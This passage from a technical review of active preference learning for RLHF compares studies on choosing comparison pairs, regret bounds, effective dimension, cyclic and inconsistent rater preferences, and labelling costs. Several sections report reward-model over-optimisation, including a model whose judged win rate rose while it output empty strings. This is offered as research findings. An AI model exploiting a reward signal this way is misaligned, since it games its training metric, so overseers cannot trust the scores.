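| Half 90%, half 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| Half 95%, half 65% | 80% | 0.0225 | 0.11 bits |
| All 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 bits |

In the first row, every head predicts that the responses are equally good, so the rater's choice is random and gives the learner no reason to change any head. In the second row, half of the heads must be badly wrong, and a single choice is good evidence about which half. The pair in the third row has a clear favourite, but asking about it is still more useful than asking about the first.

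Asghari and colleagues give a real example, a prompt to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral.", so the rater's choice settles which reading is right.

Choice variance is a proxy for mutual information. The inequality used in the repaired regret bound implies that the information from a choice, in nats, is at least twice the variance. For the second row, this lower bound is 0.32 nats, and the true value is 0.37. Unlike the bonus in Approximate-IDS, choice variance measures only what the rater's answer could reveal, so it leaves out rewards that nobody reports.

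The rule isn't full IDS, because it doesn't account for expected regret. The learner will show a terrible response if the heads' predictions about it differ enough. The only protection is that all 16 candidates come from the current model, which writes fewer terrible responses as it improves.

### The projected thousandfold gain

The advantage over offline RLHF grows with the number of choices, so the team fitted a curve to each method and extended both:

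w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b).

Here w(n) is the win rate after n choices, and a and b are constants fitted separately to each method. The win rate is 50% at n = a, and a larger b makes it rise faster. On these curves, a million choices with information-directed selection give the same win rate as a billion with offline RLHF.

That figure depends heavily on the exponents. Setting the two curves equal shows that the gain grows like n^(b₁/b₂ − 1), where b₁ is the exponent for the information-directed method and b₂ is the exponent for the offline one. A gain of 10 at 20,000 choices and 1,000 at a million implies that b₁ is about 2.2 times b₂. If b₁ were 1.5 times b₂, the gain at a million choices would be about 70.

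The tenfold gain was measured, but the thousandfold gain depends on two curves keeping their shape far beyond the data. A million choices is five times the number of training prompts, and a billion is 5,000 times that number. The formula also assumes that win rates keep rising towards 100%, but a model with 9 billion parameters may level off well before that.

### How much came from choosing the pairs?

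The tenfold figure compares the complete method with offline RLHF, so it includes the effect of every difference between them. Isolating the effect of selection requires comparing the information-directed method with online RLHF, which draws the same number of responses and picks two at random. The information-directed method also has a more elaborate main head, but the team found that such a head didn't help the other methods. The paper's chart shows clearly better win rates for the information-directed method than for online RLHF, but the paper gives no figure for how many choices selection alone saves.

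Much of the rest comes from online updating, which worked only with an "affirmative nudge". Suppose the reward model gives response A a 70% chance of beating response B. Training then raises the probability of A with a weight of 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 and lowers the probability of B with a weight of −0.2. The nudge adds a small constant to both weights. If the constant is 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15.

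Without the nudge, the win rate of online RLHF rose for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the model avoided it, but both left the model with a lower win rate than the nudge did. The paper doesn't explain why the nudge works. A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a bad response moves probability to other text, some of it worse, and the nudge keeps a little more probability on text the model already writes. Both online methods use the nudge, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it probably explains much of their lead over offline training.

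The online methods also make more use of the reward model. For every choice they collect, they train the language model on eight ordered pairs, six of which combine a response that scored near the top of its group of 16 with one that scored near the bottom. The offline method uses two ordered pairs per prompt, made from one random pair. Keeping a reward model also mattered. The team's best attempt at updating the language model directly from the choices, without a reward model, improved on offline RLHF but fell well short of online RLHF.

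Other researchers can't easily measure these shares themselves. Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results. The paper omits the size of the nudge, the learning rates and the strength of the KL penalty, and its prompts come from an internal collection.

### Random pairs do just as well

Oh and colleagues used online DPO to train four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They tested harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples per task. The labels came from several AI judges, ranging from a weak reward model called DeBERTa to GPT-5. The win rate is again measured against the starting model, by the same judge that supplied the labels.

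Their active method follows a rule that Muldrew and colleagues proposed in 2024. It first keeps the prompts where the model's responses have the highest entropy. From those prompts, it picks the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, the reward that DPO computes from the model's own probabilities.

Across 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17. It won all six combinations in which a model from the GPT-5 family was the judge:

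| Task | Judge | Trained model | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

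In two of these cases, the model trained with active selection won slightly less than 50% of the judged comparisons against the model before training.

Active selection did appear to help preserve accuracy on standard benchmarks. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average accuracy fell by 9.6 points with a safety-focused judge called Beaver and by 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With active selection, it hardly changed. The spread of the results suggests that the Beaver average reflects a loss of nearly 28 points in one of the three runs and little change in the other two. Over all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six with random pairs and in three with active selection. This is weak evidence of a stabilising effect because there were only three runs each. For Llama-3.2-3B trained on instructions with DeBERTa, however, accuracy collapsed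 with active selection rather than with random pairs.

One of these collapses shows that a higher win rate doesn't always mean better answers. As Gemma-2B trained against Beaver, its answers shrank from about 206 characters until it returned an empty string for all 16 test prompts, yet its win rate as scored by Beaver rose above 70%. The DeepMind study also used the same simulator for both the labels and the final win rates, and it reports no separate benchmark scores.

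The active rule took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random pairs. With batches of 64, this adds less than 3 seconds of GPU time per comparison. The extra time isn't worthwhile if the rule gives no gain, but if it did, the added GPU time would cost little compared with a human judgement.

### The two studies tested different things

High response entropy means that a model can answer in many ways. A request to name a cat has high entropy even if the learner can predict exactly how much people will like each name. The reward difference is an even worse measure of uncertainty, because the rule prefers pairs where the model predicts a clear winner. At a predicted difference of 3, the model gives the response with the higher predicted reward a 95% chance of winning. DPO barely changes the model if the judge agrees with that prediction,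 but the change is 20 times larger if the judge disagrees.

The rule therefore works well only if the model is often confident and wrong. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, saw this when they tested a similar rule. On Llama-2-7B, it did well in the first round, when the reward estimates were poor, but later fell behind random selection. They suggest that most of the confident predictions were right by then, so the labels only confirmed them.

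Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule. They attribute the result to the strength of modern pretrained models, whose samples may already be varied and informative enough. This explanation is close to the theoretical argument for greedy sampling, but their experiment can't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that the rule picks the wrong pairs. The experiment also gives no evidence about ensembles, because the rule doesn't use one.

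### An earlier test of choice variance

An ensemble doesn't guarantee success either. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (*Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, 2024) tested the same choice-variance rule, which they call infomax, two years before the larger study. They kept a small model, Gemini Nano, fixed and trained only a reward model, which had an ensemble of 10 heads. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and the learner picked two to compare. In the final test, the reward model picked the best of 100 responses.

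Choice variance did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which draws two heads at random and shows the response that each scores highest. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many choices to reach the win rate that random pairs reached after 30,000. A learner that used a single reward model and favoured high-scoring responses also beat random pairs, but by much less.

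Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that choice variance wastes questions on clearly poor responses, because the learner may still be unsure exactly how poor they are. Resolving that uncertainty doesn't help the learner find the best response. Double Thompson sampling avoids this waste by showing only responses that might be the best.

The most likely reason the same rule did so well in 2026 is that the language model was learning too. A fixed model keeps writing the same poor responses, and 100 candidates will nearly always include a strange one that the heads disagree about. In the 2026 study, the model gradually stopped writing poor responses, and the learner had only 16 candidates to choose from. That study also used ten times as many heads, so this explanation remains a guess until someone varies these factors one at a time.

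### Good questions can be bad training examples

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison of selection rules. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 different language models wrote a response. An ensemble reward model estimated the quality of each response and its own uncertainty, a rule picked two responses, and an AI judge labelled them. The team then used the labelled pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

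| Rule | What it looks for | Average gain on four benchmarks | Gain on a reward-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing in particular | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain choice | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

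The team treats differences below 0.008 in the third column and 0.02 in the fourth as noise. The two standard exploration rules therefore did clearly worse than random pairs for DPO, and InfoMax was no better than random for reward modelling. The team's own rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did far better for DPO: 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either rule gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random pairs came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which measures how much a judge likes the responses.

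This seems to conflict with the theory, in which a choice between very unequal responses carries little information, because DPO does more than learn from the label which response is better. It also trains the model on the two responses. If both are good, as they usually are with double Thompson sampling, DPO makes the model less likely to produce one of them even though it is only slightly worse. A good response paired with a bad one is a much clearer example, even if the learner could have predicted the label.

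Asghari and colleagues separate these two uses. They send the uncertain pair, whose responses are close or confusing, to the rater to improve the reward model. Most of the language model's training then uses other pairs, selected because the reward model scores their responses far apart in quality. This separation may explain how choice variance could succeed there and fail with DPO.

A reward model seems to need comparisons that cover many kinds of response and differ moderately in reward, as *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) recommends. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also found that random pairs worked well for reward modelling, and attributes this to the pairs' diversity.

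How well each sampling method does also depends on the training algorithm. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related algorithms, IPO and SimPO, random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better, although they needed large datasets. DRTS and DeltaUCB were still among the best and needed far fewer pairs.

### Smaller gains from other rules

Lin and colleagues designed their own rule for finding pairs unlike those already labelled. They describe each pair by its gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would alter the predicted difference in reward. The learner picks the pair whose gradient direction is least like those it has already recorded, adds that pair to the record, and repeats. In each round it chose 50 pairs out of 3,000, and a reward model labelled them.

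This rule generally led to higher rewards than random selection in tests with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarisation and long question answering. The lead didn't always last, and in one experiment the methods ended with about the same reward. Lin and colleagues expect the choice of rule to matter less with noisy labels and with larger models.

Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, borrow a measure from finance, the average return divided by its standard deviation. The "return" here is how far a label would move the model's parameters. Let p be the model's predicted chance that the first response wins. The parameters move by an amount proportional to 1 − p if it does win and to p if it loses. Treating the two outcomes as equally likely gives

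Sharpe ratio = 1 / |1 − 2p|.

The ratio is 10 at p = 0.45 and 1.25 at p = 0.9, so the rule picks the pairs closest to a predicted 50–50. A second version weights the outcomes by their predicted probabilities, but algebra shows that it ranks the pairs in the same order. Neither version distinguishes a pair the learner has not yet learned to predict from one where the responses are equally good.

The rule still helped when Belakaria and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B with two public datasets of human preferences, using labels for less than 18% of the pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained models had a win rate up to 5% higher than models trained with ordinary DPO. Avoiding pairs with an obvious winner seems to help somewhat, even without an estimate of uncertainty.

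DEPO, the method in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changes the training objective but still obtains pairs by sampling from the model. With Llama-3-8B, DEPO and online DPO scored about the same after the first round, at 62.6% and 62.4%. After the third round, DEPO scored 74.1% to online DPO's 72.5% on prompts like those in training, and 92.8% to 91.2% on more general ones. The difference was larger on AlpacaEval 2, where DEPO scored 41.6 and online DPO 36.1. In a separate test on programming problems, where running the code determined which of two programs was better, DEPO solved 18.8% of the medium-difficulty problems and online DPO solved 14.5%.

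The same experiments provide some evidence about the fixed baseline in Qi and colleagues' algorithm. DEPO's average reward after three rounds was 0.21 when both responses came from the current model, but −2.63 when one came from the previous round's model and the other from the starting model. This difference fits the prediction that comparisons with a weak, unchanging opponent are less useful, though part of it may come from using the previous round's model instead of the current one.

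### What goes with a large gain?

| Study | How it explores | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Choice variance | Offline RLHF | Over 10 times fewer choices |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Double Thompson sampling | Random pairs from a fixed model | About 10 times fewer choices |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Largest plausible difference in quality | Random pairs from 30 models | Better with 5,000–10,000 pairs than with 60,000 |
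| Lin and colleagues | Unfamiliar gradients | Random pairs from the current model | Generally higher reward |
| Belakaria and colleagues | Predictions near 50–50 | Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset | Up to 5% higher win rate |
| DEPO | Bonus for unfamiliar pairs during training | Online DPO | 1.6 points higher win rate |
| Oh and colleagues | Response entropy and reward difference | Random pairs from the current model | Lower win rate in 17 of 27 cases |

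The size of the gains depends partly on the baseline. Offline RLHF is a weak baseline because its responses never improve. Online DPO and random pairs from the current model are much stronger baselines, and the gains over them are mostly modest.

The range of candidates also seems to matter. Of the two largest gains over random selection, one came from choosing among 100 samples and the other from choosing among the responses of 30 models. A learner that chooses between a few similar answers from one model has less to gain. This may be why looking for large differences in quality helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues, although DRTS and DeltaUCB also account for uncertainty.

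The three largest gains all came from methods with an ensemble reward model. But an ensemble isn't sufficient, since Melikidze and colleagues used one and still got poor results from InfoMax. The rule for choosing comparisons also has to suit how the labels will be used, because a rule that works for training a reward model can be harmful for DPO.

Model size is a less convincing explanation. Lin and colleagues and Oh and colleagues both suspect that selection helps stronger models less, but the DeepMind study used the largest model and found one of the largest gains. None of the studies trained a model with more than 9 billion parameters.

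The source of the labels may matter more. In both Google studies, a simulator made every choice according to the Bradley–Terry model, which the learner's reward model also assumes. Real people get tired, disagree with one another and sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An ensemble trained on their choices could make confident errors that never arise with a simulator. Only one of the seven studies, by Belakaria and colleagues, trained on people's choices, and its gain was one of the small ones.

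## What do the bounds imply for training a real language model?

In principle, a developer should be able to use a regret bound to work out how many comparisons to buy. In the experiments, tens of thousands of comparisons were enough to improve a language model a great deal, but the formulas give very different numbers for the sizes of real models.

### From ten states to 10⁵⁴

Google's Gemma models have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A response of ten tokens, or about seven words, can be any of 256,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁵⁴ texts, and the token-level problem treats each one as a separate state. For this problem, the tabular bound of Qi and colleagues drops below the largest possible loss only after about 10⁶⁴ comparisons. The formula assumes that nothing learned about one text applies to any other, even if the two differ only by a comma.

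Linear rewards avoid this problem. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian et al., 2025) suggests taking the features from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. The learner then has to find one weight per feature. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 such features (Luo, Yang et al., 2025, *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*).

If regret is d√T, the average loss per round is d/√T, so reaching an average loss of 0.1 with 4,096 features takes (4,096/0.1)² ≈ 1.7 billion comparisons. Li and colleagues prove a larger bound, of order d√(T/κ), where κ is again the smallest slope of the sigmoid. The table shows how many comparisons these formulas require for an average loss of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

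| Features d | Ignoring the slope | Reward range 1 | Reward range 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160,000 | 810,000 | 9 million |
| 300 | 9 million | 46 million | 510 million |
| 4,096 | 1.7 billion | 8.5 billion | 95 billion |

The dueling-bandit corollary of Qi and colleagues gives a much smaller bound, which grows with √d, but it depends on the faulty limit argument. If a single unknown number describes each feature's effect, the corollary would give an average loss of 0.1 after roughly 40 million comparisons, before adding the burn-in. For linear preferences, however, the logarithm of the covering number is of order d, as *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) restates. Russo and Van Roy's information ratio contributes another factor of d, so a sound calculation again gives d√T.

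Estimating rewards for typical responses takes far fewer comparisons. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, explain that the best achievable squared error in estimated reward differences, averaged over the compared pairs, is of order d/n after n comparisons. A typical error of 0.1 then takes about 410,000 comparisons, 4,096 times fewer than the 1.7 billion from the regret bound. The regret bound is so much larger because the learner searches a huge set of responses for the one with the highest estimated reward. That search favours responses whose reward the learner has overestimated, so the errors for the responses it picks can be much larger than the typical error.

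### How many features really matter?

The effective dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which the compared responses differ. If it were 40 instead of 4,096, the simplest formula would require 160,000 comparisons, which a large developer could collect.

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) measures it with a log-determinant. In simplified form, this is the sum of log(1 + strength) over every direction of the feature space, where strength is how strongly the pairs vary along that direction. If 40 of 4,096 directions have a strength of 1,000 and the rest have a strength of 0.001, the sum is about 280, compared with 28,300 if every direction had a strength of 1,000. The paper's regret bound is useful only if this sum grows more slowly than √T, which is about 450 after 200,000 comparisons.

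A developer can estimate the effective dimension before paying for labels, because it depends only on the responses. But a low value may just mean that the model writes similar responses. A learner that explores shows people more varied text, which raises the value.

Labels can show which directions affect people's choices. Luo and colleagues took the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses in 550,000 comparisons and found the directions along which those differences varied most. They tested the top 100 directions one at a time. With a Llama-3 reward model, scoring responses by the first direction alone identified the preferred response 86.9% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 86.2% for a last layer trained in the usual way. The best directions for narrower qualities, such as humour and scientific rigour, were all among the first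 40.

This is encouraging, but the features came from networks already trained as reward models. Earlier comparisons had therefore shaped the features, which is probably part of the reason so few directions mattered.

Yao and colleagues trained a reward model with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. The model was built on a small Llama model with 2,048 features, and it kept about 92 of them when trained on 800 comparisons and about 154 when trained on 3,200. If only k of d features matter, the squared error after n comparisons falls like (k/n) log(d/k). For k = 154, that means about a fifth as many comparisons as when all 2,048 features matter. But the number of features kept was still rising with more data, so the true k may be higher than 154. The result applies to the average error on a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't give a regret bound.

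A simple test is to fit the reward model's last layer on the top 10, 40, 100 and 400 directions and see where its accuracy on new human comparisons stops improving. The linear theory assumes fixed features, but they change whenever training updates the rest of the network, so the developer would have to repeat the test during training.

### When no reward function fits

Most of the bounds assume that one of the candidate reward functions predicts people's choices correctly. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* also covers general preferences, but it still assumes that the true preference model is among the candidates.

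A group of raters can violate this assumption even if each rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can reproduce a group's majority preferences only if those preferences contain no such cycle.

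More data or a larger network won't help. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a cycle with the same probabilities to show that no reward fits it, however rich the features. Under Bradley–Terry, a preference of two thirds requires a reward gap of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would have to sum to 2.08, but reward differences around any cycle sum to zero.

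The choice of comparisons then affects which rewards the learner ends up with, as well as how fast it learns. If it compares all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the responses equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair. If it compares only A with B and B with C, the best fit predicts that people prefer A to C 80% of the time, but the true figure is 33%. A learner that chooses comparisons by their uncertainty might never detect this error, because every member of its ensemble could predict 80%.

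Lee and colleagues allow cyclic preferences, but their bound of order d²√T requires many comparisons at this scale. Under that bound, an average loss of 0.1, measured in win rates, takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ comparisons with 4,096 features and about 260 million with 40. Both figures leave out the factors for coverage and slope. Psychologists have described cyclic choices since the 1950s, but none of the papers reviewed here establishes how often cycles distort the training of a language model.

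### Raters who disagree with others and with themselves

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as random noise around one fixed reward. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement can also come from ambiguous questions and real differences in values. Pooling everyone's choices hides these differences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues, such as text formatting.

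People are also inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at cases where the same person had rated responses to two similar prompts. The typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of these cases in the PRISM dataset, and in about a third in the PluriHarms dataset. Some of the differences may be justified because the prompts were not identical, but the ratings are still far from showing one stable set of preferences.

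Inconsistent answers slow the learner down and can also make a Bradley–Terry model's predictions wrong. Suppose one answer in three is a coin flip. Even the best response then wins at most 83% of its comparisons. If A is 5 units better than B, and B is 5 units better than C, then A beats B 83% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A Bradley–Terry model that fits those two results predicts that A beats C 96% of the time, but A still wins only 83%.

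A rater's mood can also change partway through a response. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) models this with hidden internal states such as frustration or confidence. A simple remedy is to let the reward depend on everything the rater has read so far. But if the learner treats each possible history as a separate state, part of the regret bound grows exponentially with the length of the response, the same growth that produced 10⁵⁴ states from ten tokens. The paper's algorithms avoid this growth when the internal states have enough structure, but they assume that the history determines the rater's state, so they don't cover a rater who was already tired before starting.

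### Beliefs and policies that a computer can handle

The theorem of Qi and colleagues also requires exact Bayesian updating, which is impossible for a network with billions of parameters. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that an ordinary reward model provides no measure of its own uncertainty. The usual substitutes are an ensemble or a Bayesian treatment of the last layer alone. The last-layer treatment is exact only if the features are right and a bell curve describes the remaining uncertainty well.

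*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several of these methods by their accuracy and calibration. A well-calibrated model's predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. The size of the network and the model it started from affected the results most, and the paper suggests starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. A developer can run a similar check by collecting pairs where the ensemble's lower limit on the win probability is around 80%. If people pick the favoured response in only 65% of these pairs, the ensemble is overconfident, and a rule based on its disagreement will miss comparisons that the learner needs.

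The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the best of all possible policies in every round, whereas real training takes a limited number of gradient steps from the current model. Asghari and colleagues choose from only 16 responses, so they can't select a good response that isn't among them. Foster and colleagues proved that finding rare good responses may take an enormous number of draws.

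### Low regret on the wrong reward

Suppose the learned reward is still wrong by up to e for some responses after unlimited data. The learner may then underrate the best response by e and overrate another by e, so its preferred response can be 2e worse than the best. True regret can therefore be as high as

regret measured by the learned reward + 2eT.

With e = 0.05, the second term is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and 100,000 after a million. It grows in proportion to T, so better exploration that shrinks only the first term can't restore √T growth.

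Training also favors the responses whose rewards the learner most overestimates. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good, and the learner's reward estimates for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The response with the highest estimate will seem about 0.32 better than average, although it is no better. Comparisons that include this response would correct a random error, but not one that every candidate reward function shares.

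This is usually called reward model over-optimisation. The score keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, as in the collapses that Oh and colleagues saw, some at win rates above 90%. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of labelling and training with a known true reward. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round as the reward models improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable approach, although it limited how much training could improve the model. These results are some evidence for collecting new comparisons during training and against continuing indefinitely from the latest model.

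Even a perfect fit to pooled choices can leave many people dissatisfied. If 60% of users always prefer concise answers and 40% always prefer thorough ones, the pooled data look exactly like the choices of one noisy person with a reward gap of 0.405 between the two styles. Without a KL penalty, the best policy writes only concise answers, and it has zero regret even though 40% of users never get the kind of answer they want.

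Luo and colleagues suggest instead combining several preference directions, with different weights for each user. Their best single direction for user-friendliness was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 71.9% for one general reward. They picked that direction after seeing the test results, so the gain is somewhat exaggerated, but it suggests that a single reward leaves out information the features already contain.

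### What does it cost to save a label?

The information-directed method that Asghari and colleagues describe reaches the same win rate as their offline method with a tenth of the labels and slightly less text generation. For each label, it generates 16 responses to one prompt and 16 to a second prompt for extra training, or 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels. The offline method generates two responses for each label and two more when it trains the language model, or 800,000 responses for 200,000 labels.

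Measuring uncertainty also takes little compute. For a Bayesian last layer with d features, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* puts the extra compute at about d² operations per response. With 4,096 features, that is about 17 million operations, or roughly 0.2% of what an 8-billion-parameter model uses to process a single token. Ensembles of separate large networks need far more compute, but the 100 small heads in the DeepMind experiment shared one network.

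Updating the reward estimate can also take little computation. If a learner refits its estimate to all past comparisons whenever a new one arrives, the total computing time grows roughly like T². Li and colleagues update a linear reward using only the newest comparison and a running summary of the past, so the total time grows like T and the storage stays constant.

The delay is harder to avoid. With an update after every 64 choices, 20,000 choices require 313 updates in sequence. A simulated rater answers immediately, but if people took a day to return each batch, the same run would take ten months, and if they took a week, six years. A developer could collect 2,000 comparisons a week for ten weeks, but the model would then change only ten times. Asghari and colleagues note that more frequent updates give larger gains, so part of the tenfold saving would probably disappear.

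Whether the saving justifies the engineering depends on the price of a label. If each human comparison costs an assumed $5, avoiding 180,000 of them saves $900,000. If an AI model makes the comparisons instead, at a plausible price of one cent per short judgement, the saving is $1,800, which wouldn't cover the engineering.

### Who or what supplies the labels?

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of feedback. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people and language models curate preference data together. Luo and colleagues used 550,000 comparisons that combine human choices with labels from GPT models. The simulated rater in the experiment by Asghari and colleagues was also trained on people's choices. Developers can also check answers automatically, for example by running code against tests or comparing a math answer with a known solution.

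Label efficiency can save at most what a developer spends on human comparisons. Needing a tenth as many comparisons saves 27% of the total training budget if comparisons account for 30% of it, but only 1.8% if they account for 2%.

An AI judge can also provide more than one bit per comparison. A person who picks the first response gives the same label whether they are 51% or 99% sure, but a language model can report its confidence as well, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* suggests. In the earlier example with a reward gap of 0.405 in an unknown direction, a single choice gives 0.029 bits about the direction. An accurate report that the first response has a 60% chance of winning reveals the direction, which is a full bit. Much of the difficulty in the regret bounds comes from the randomness of individual choices, which an accurate probability removes. But the judge's probabilities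 must match people's actual choices, and checking this still requires human labels.

Automatic checks work best when an answer is clearly right or wrong, so people are likely to be left judging taste, tone and values, where one shared reward function is least plausible. Needing fewer labels could still matter there, because a knowledgeable rater's time is expensive. Asghari and colleagues also expect responses to become too complex for people to compare without help. They propose that an AI system explain why one response is better and that a person check the explanation.

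### What can a developer use?

Three pieces of advice survive the problems with the bounds, although the evidence for each is different.

| Advice | Support from theorems | Support from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Choose pairs by uncertainty about the reward | Guarantees for linear rewards or exact Bayesian learners | Large savings in two Google studies with simulated raters, but poor results when DPO trained directly on the pairs |
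| Avoid comparisons with a predictable winner | Follows from the Bradley–Terry model | Small gains with human labels, but DPO did better on pairs that differed widely in quality |
| Replace the opponent as the model improves | Proofs that a weak fixed opponent can stall some learners, and better bounds with a changing one | Consistent with DEPO's results, which didn't isolate the effect |

**Choosing by uncertainty** means looking for disagreement between reward estimates, not for predictions near 50%. For linear rewards, Li and colleagues prove that a learner that chooses its own prompts and pairs can get within order d/√(κT) of the best policy. They also cite Das and colleagues' result that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a gap that more data doesn't close. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists an earlier method with a similar worst-case guarantee.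 None of these guarantees covers an ensemble on top of a changing neural network, so the evidence for using this approach with language models is experimental.

The advice to avoid predictable comparisons applies only to the pairs that people label for the reward model, since very unequal pairs are still useful for training the language model. A few comparisons between very different kinds of response are also worth keeping. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that the number of labels needed to rank responses correctly depends on both the reward gaps and how well the comparisons connect the responses. If people only compare formal answers with formal ones and casual answers with casual ones, no number of labels will show which style they prefer.

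**Replacing the opponent** is the easiest of the three to adopt, because it needs no estimate of uncertainty. The developer draws the second response from a recent version of the model rather than the original. The benefit grows as the trained model improves on the original.
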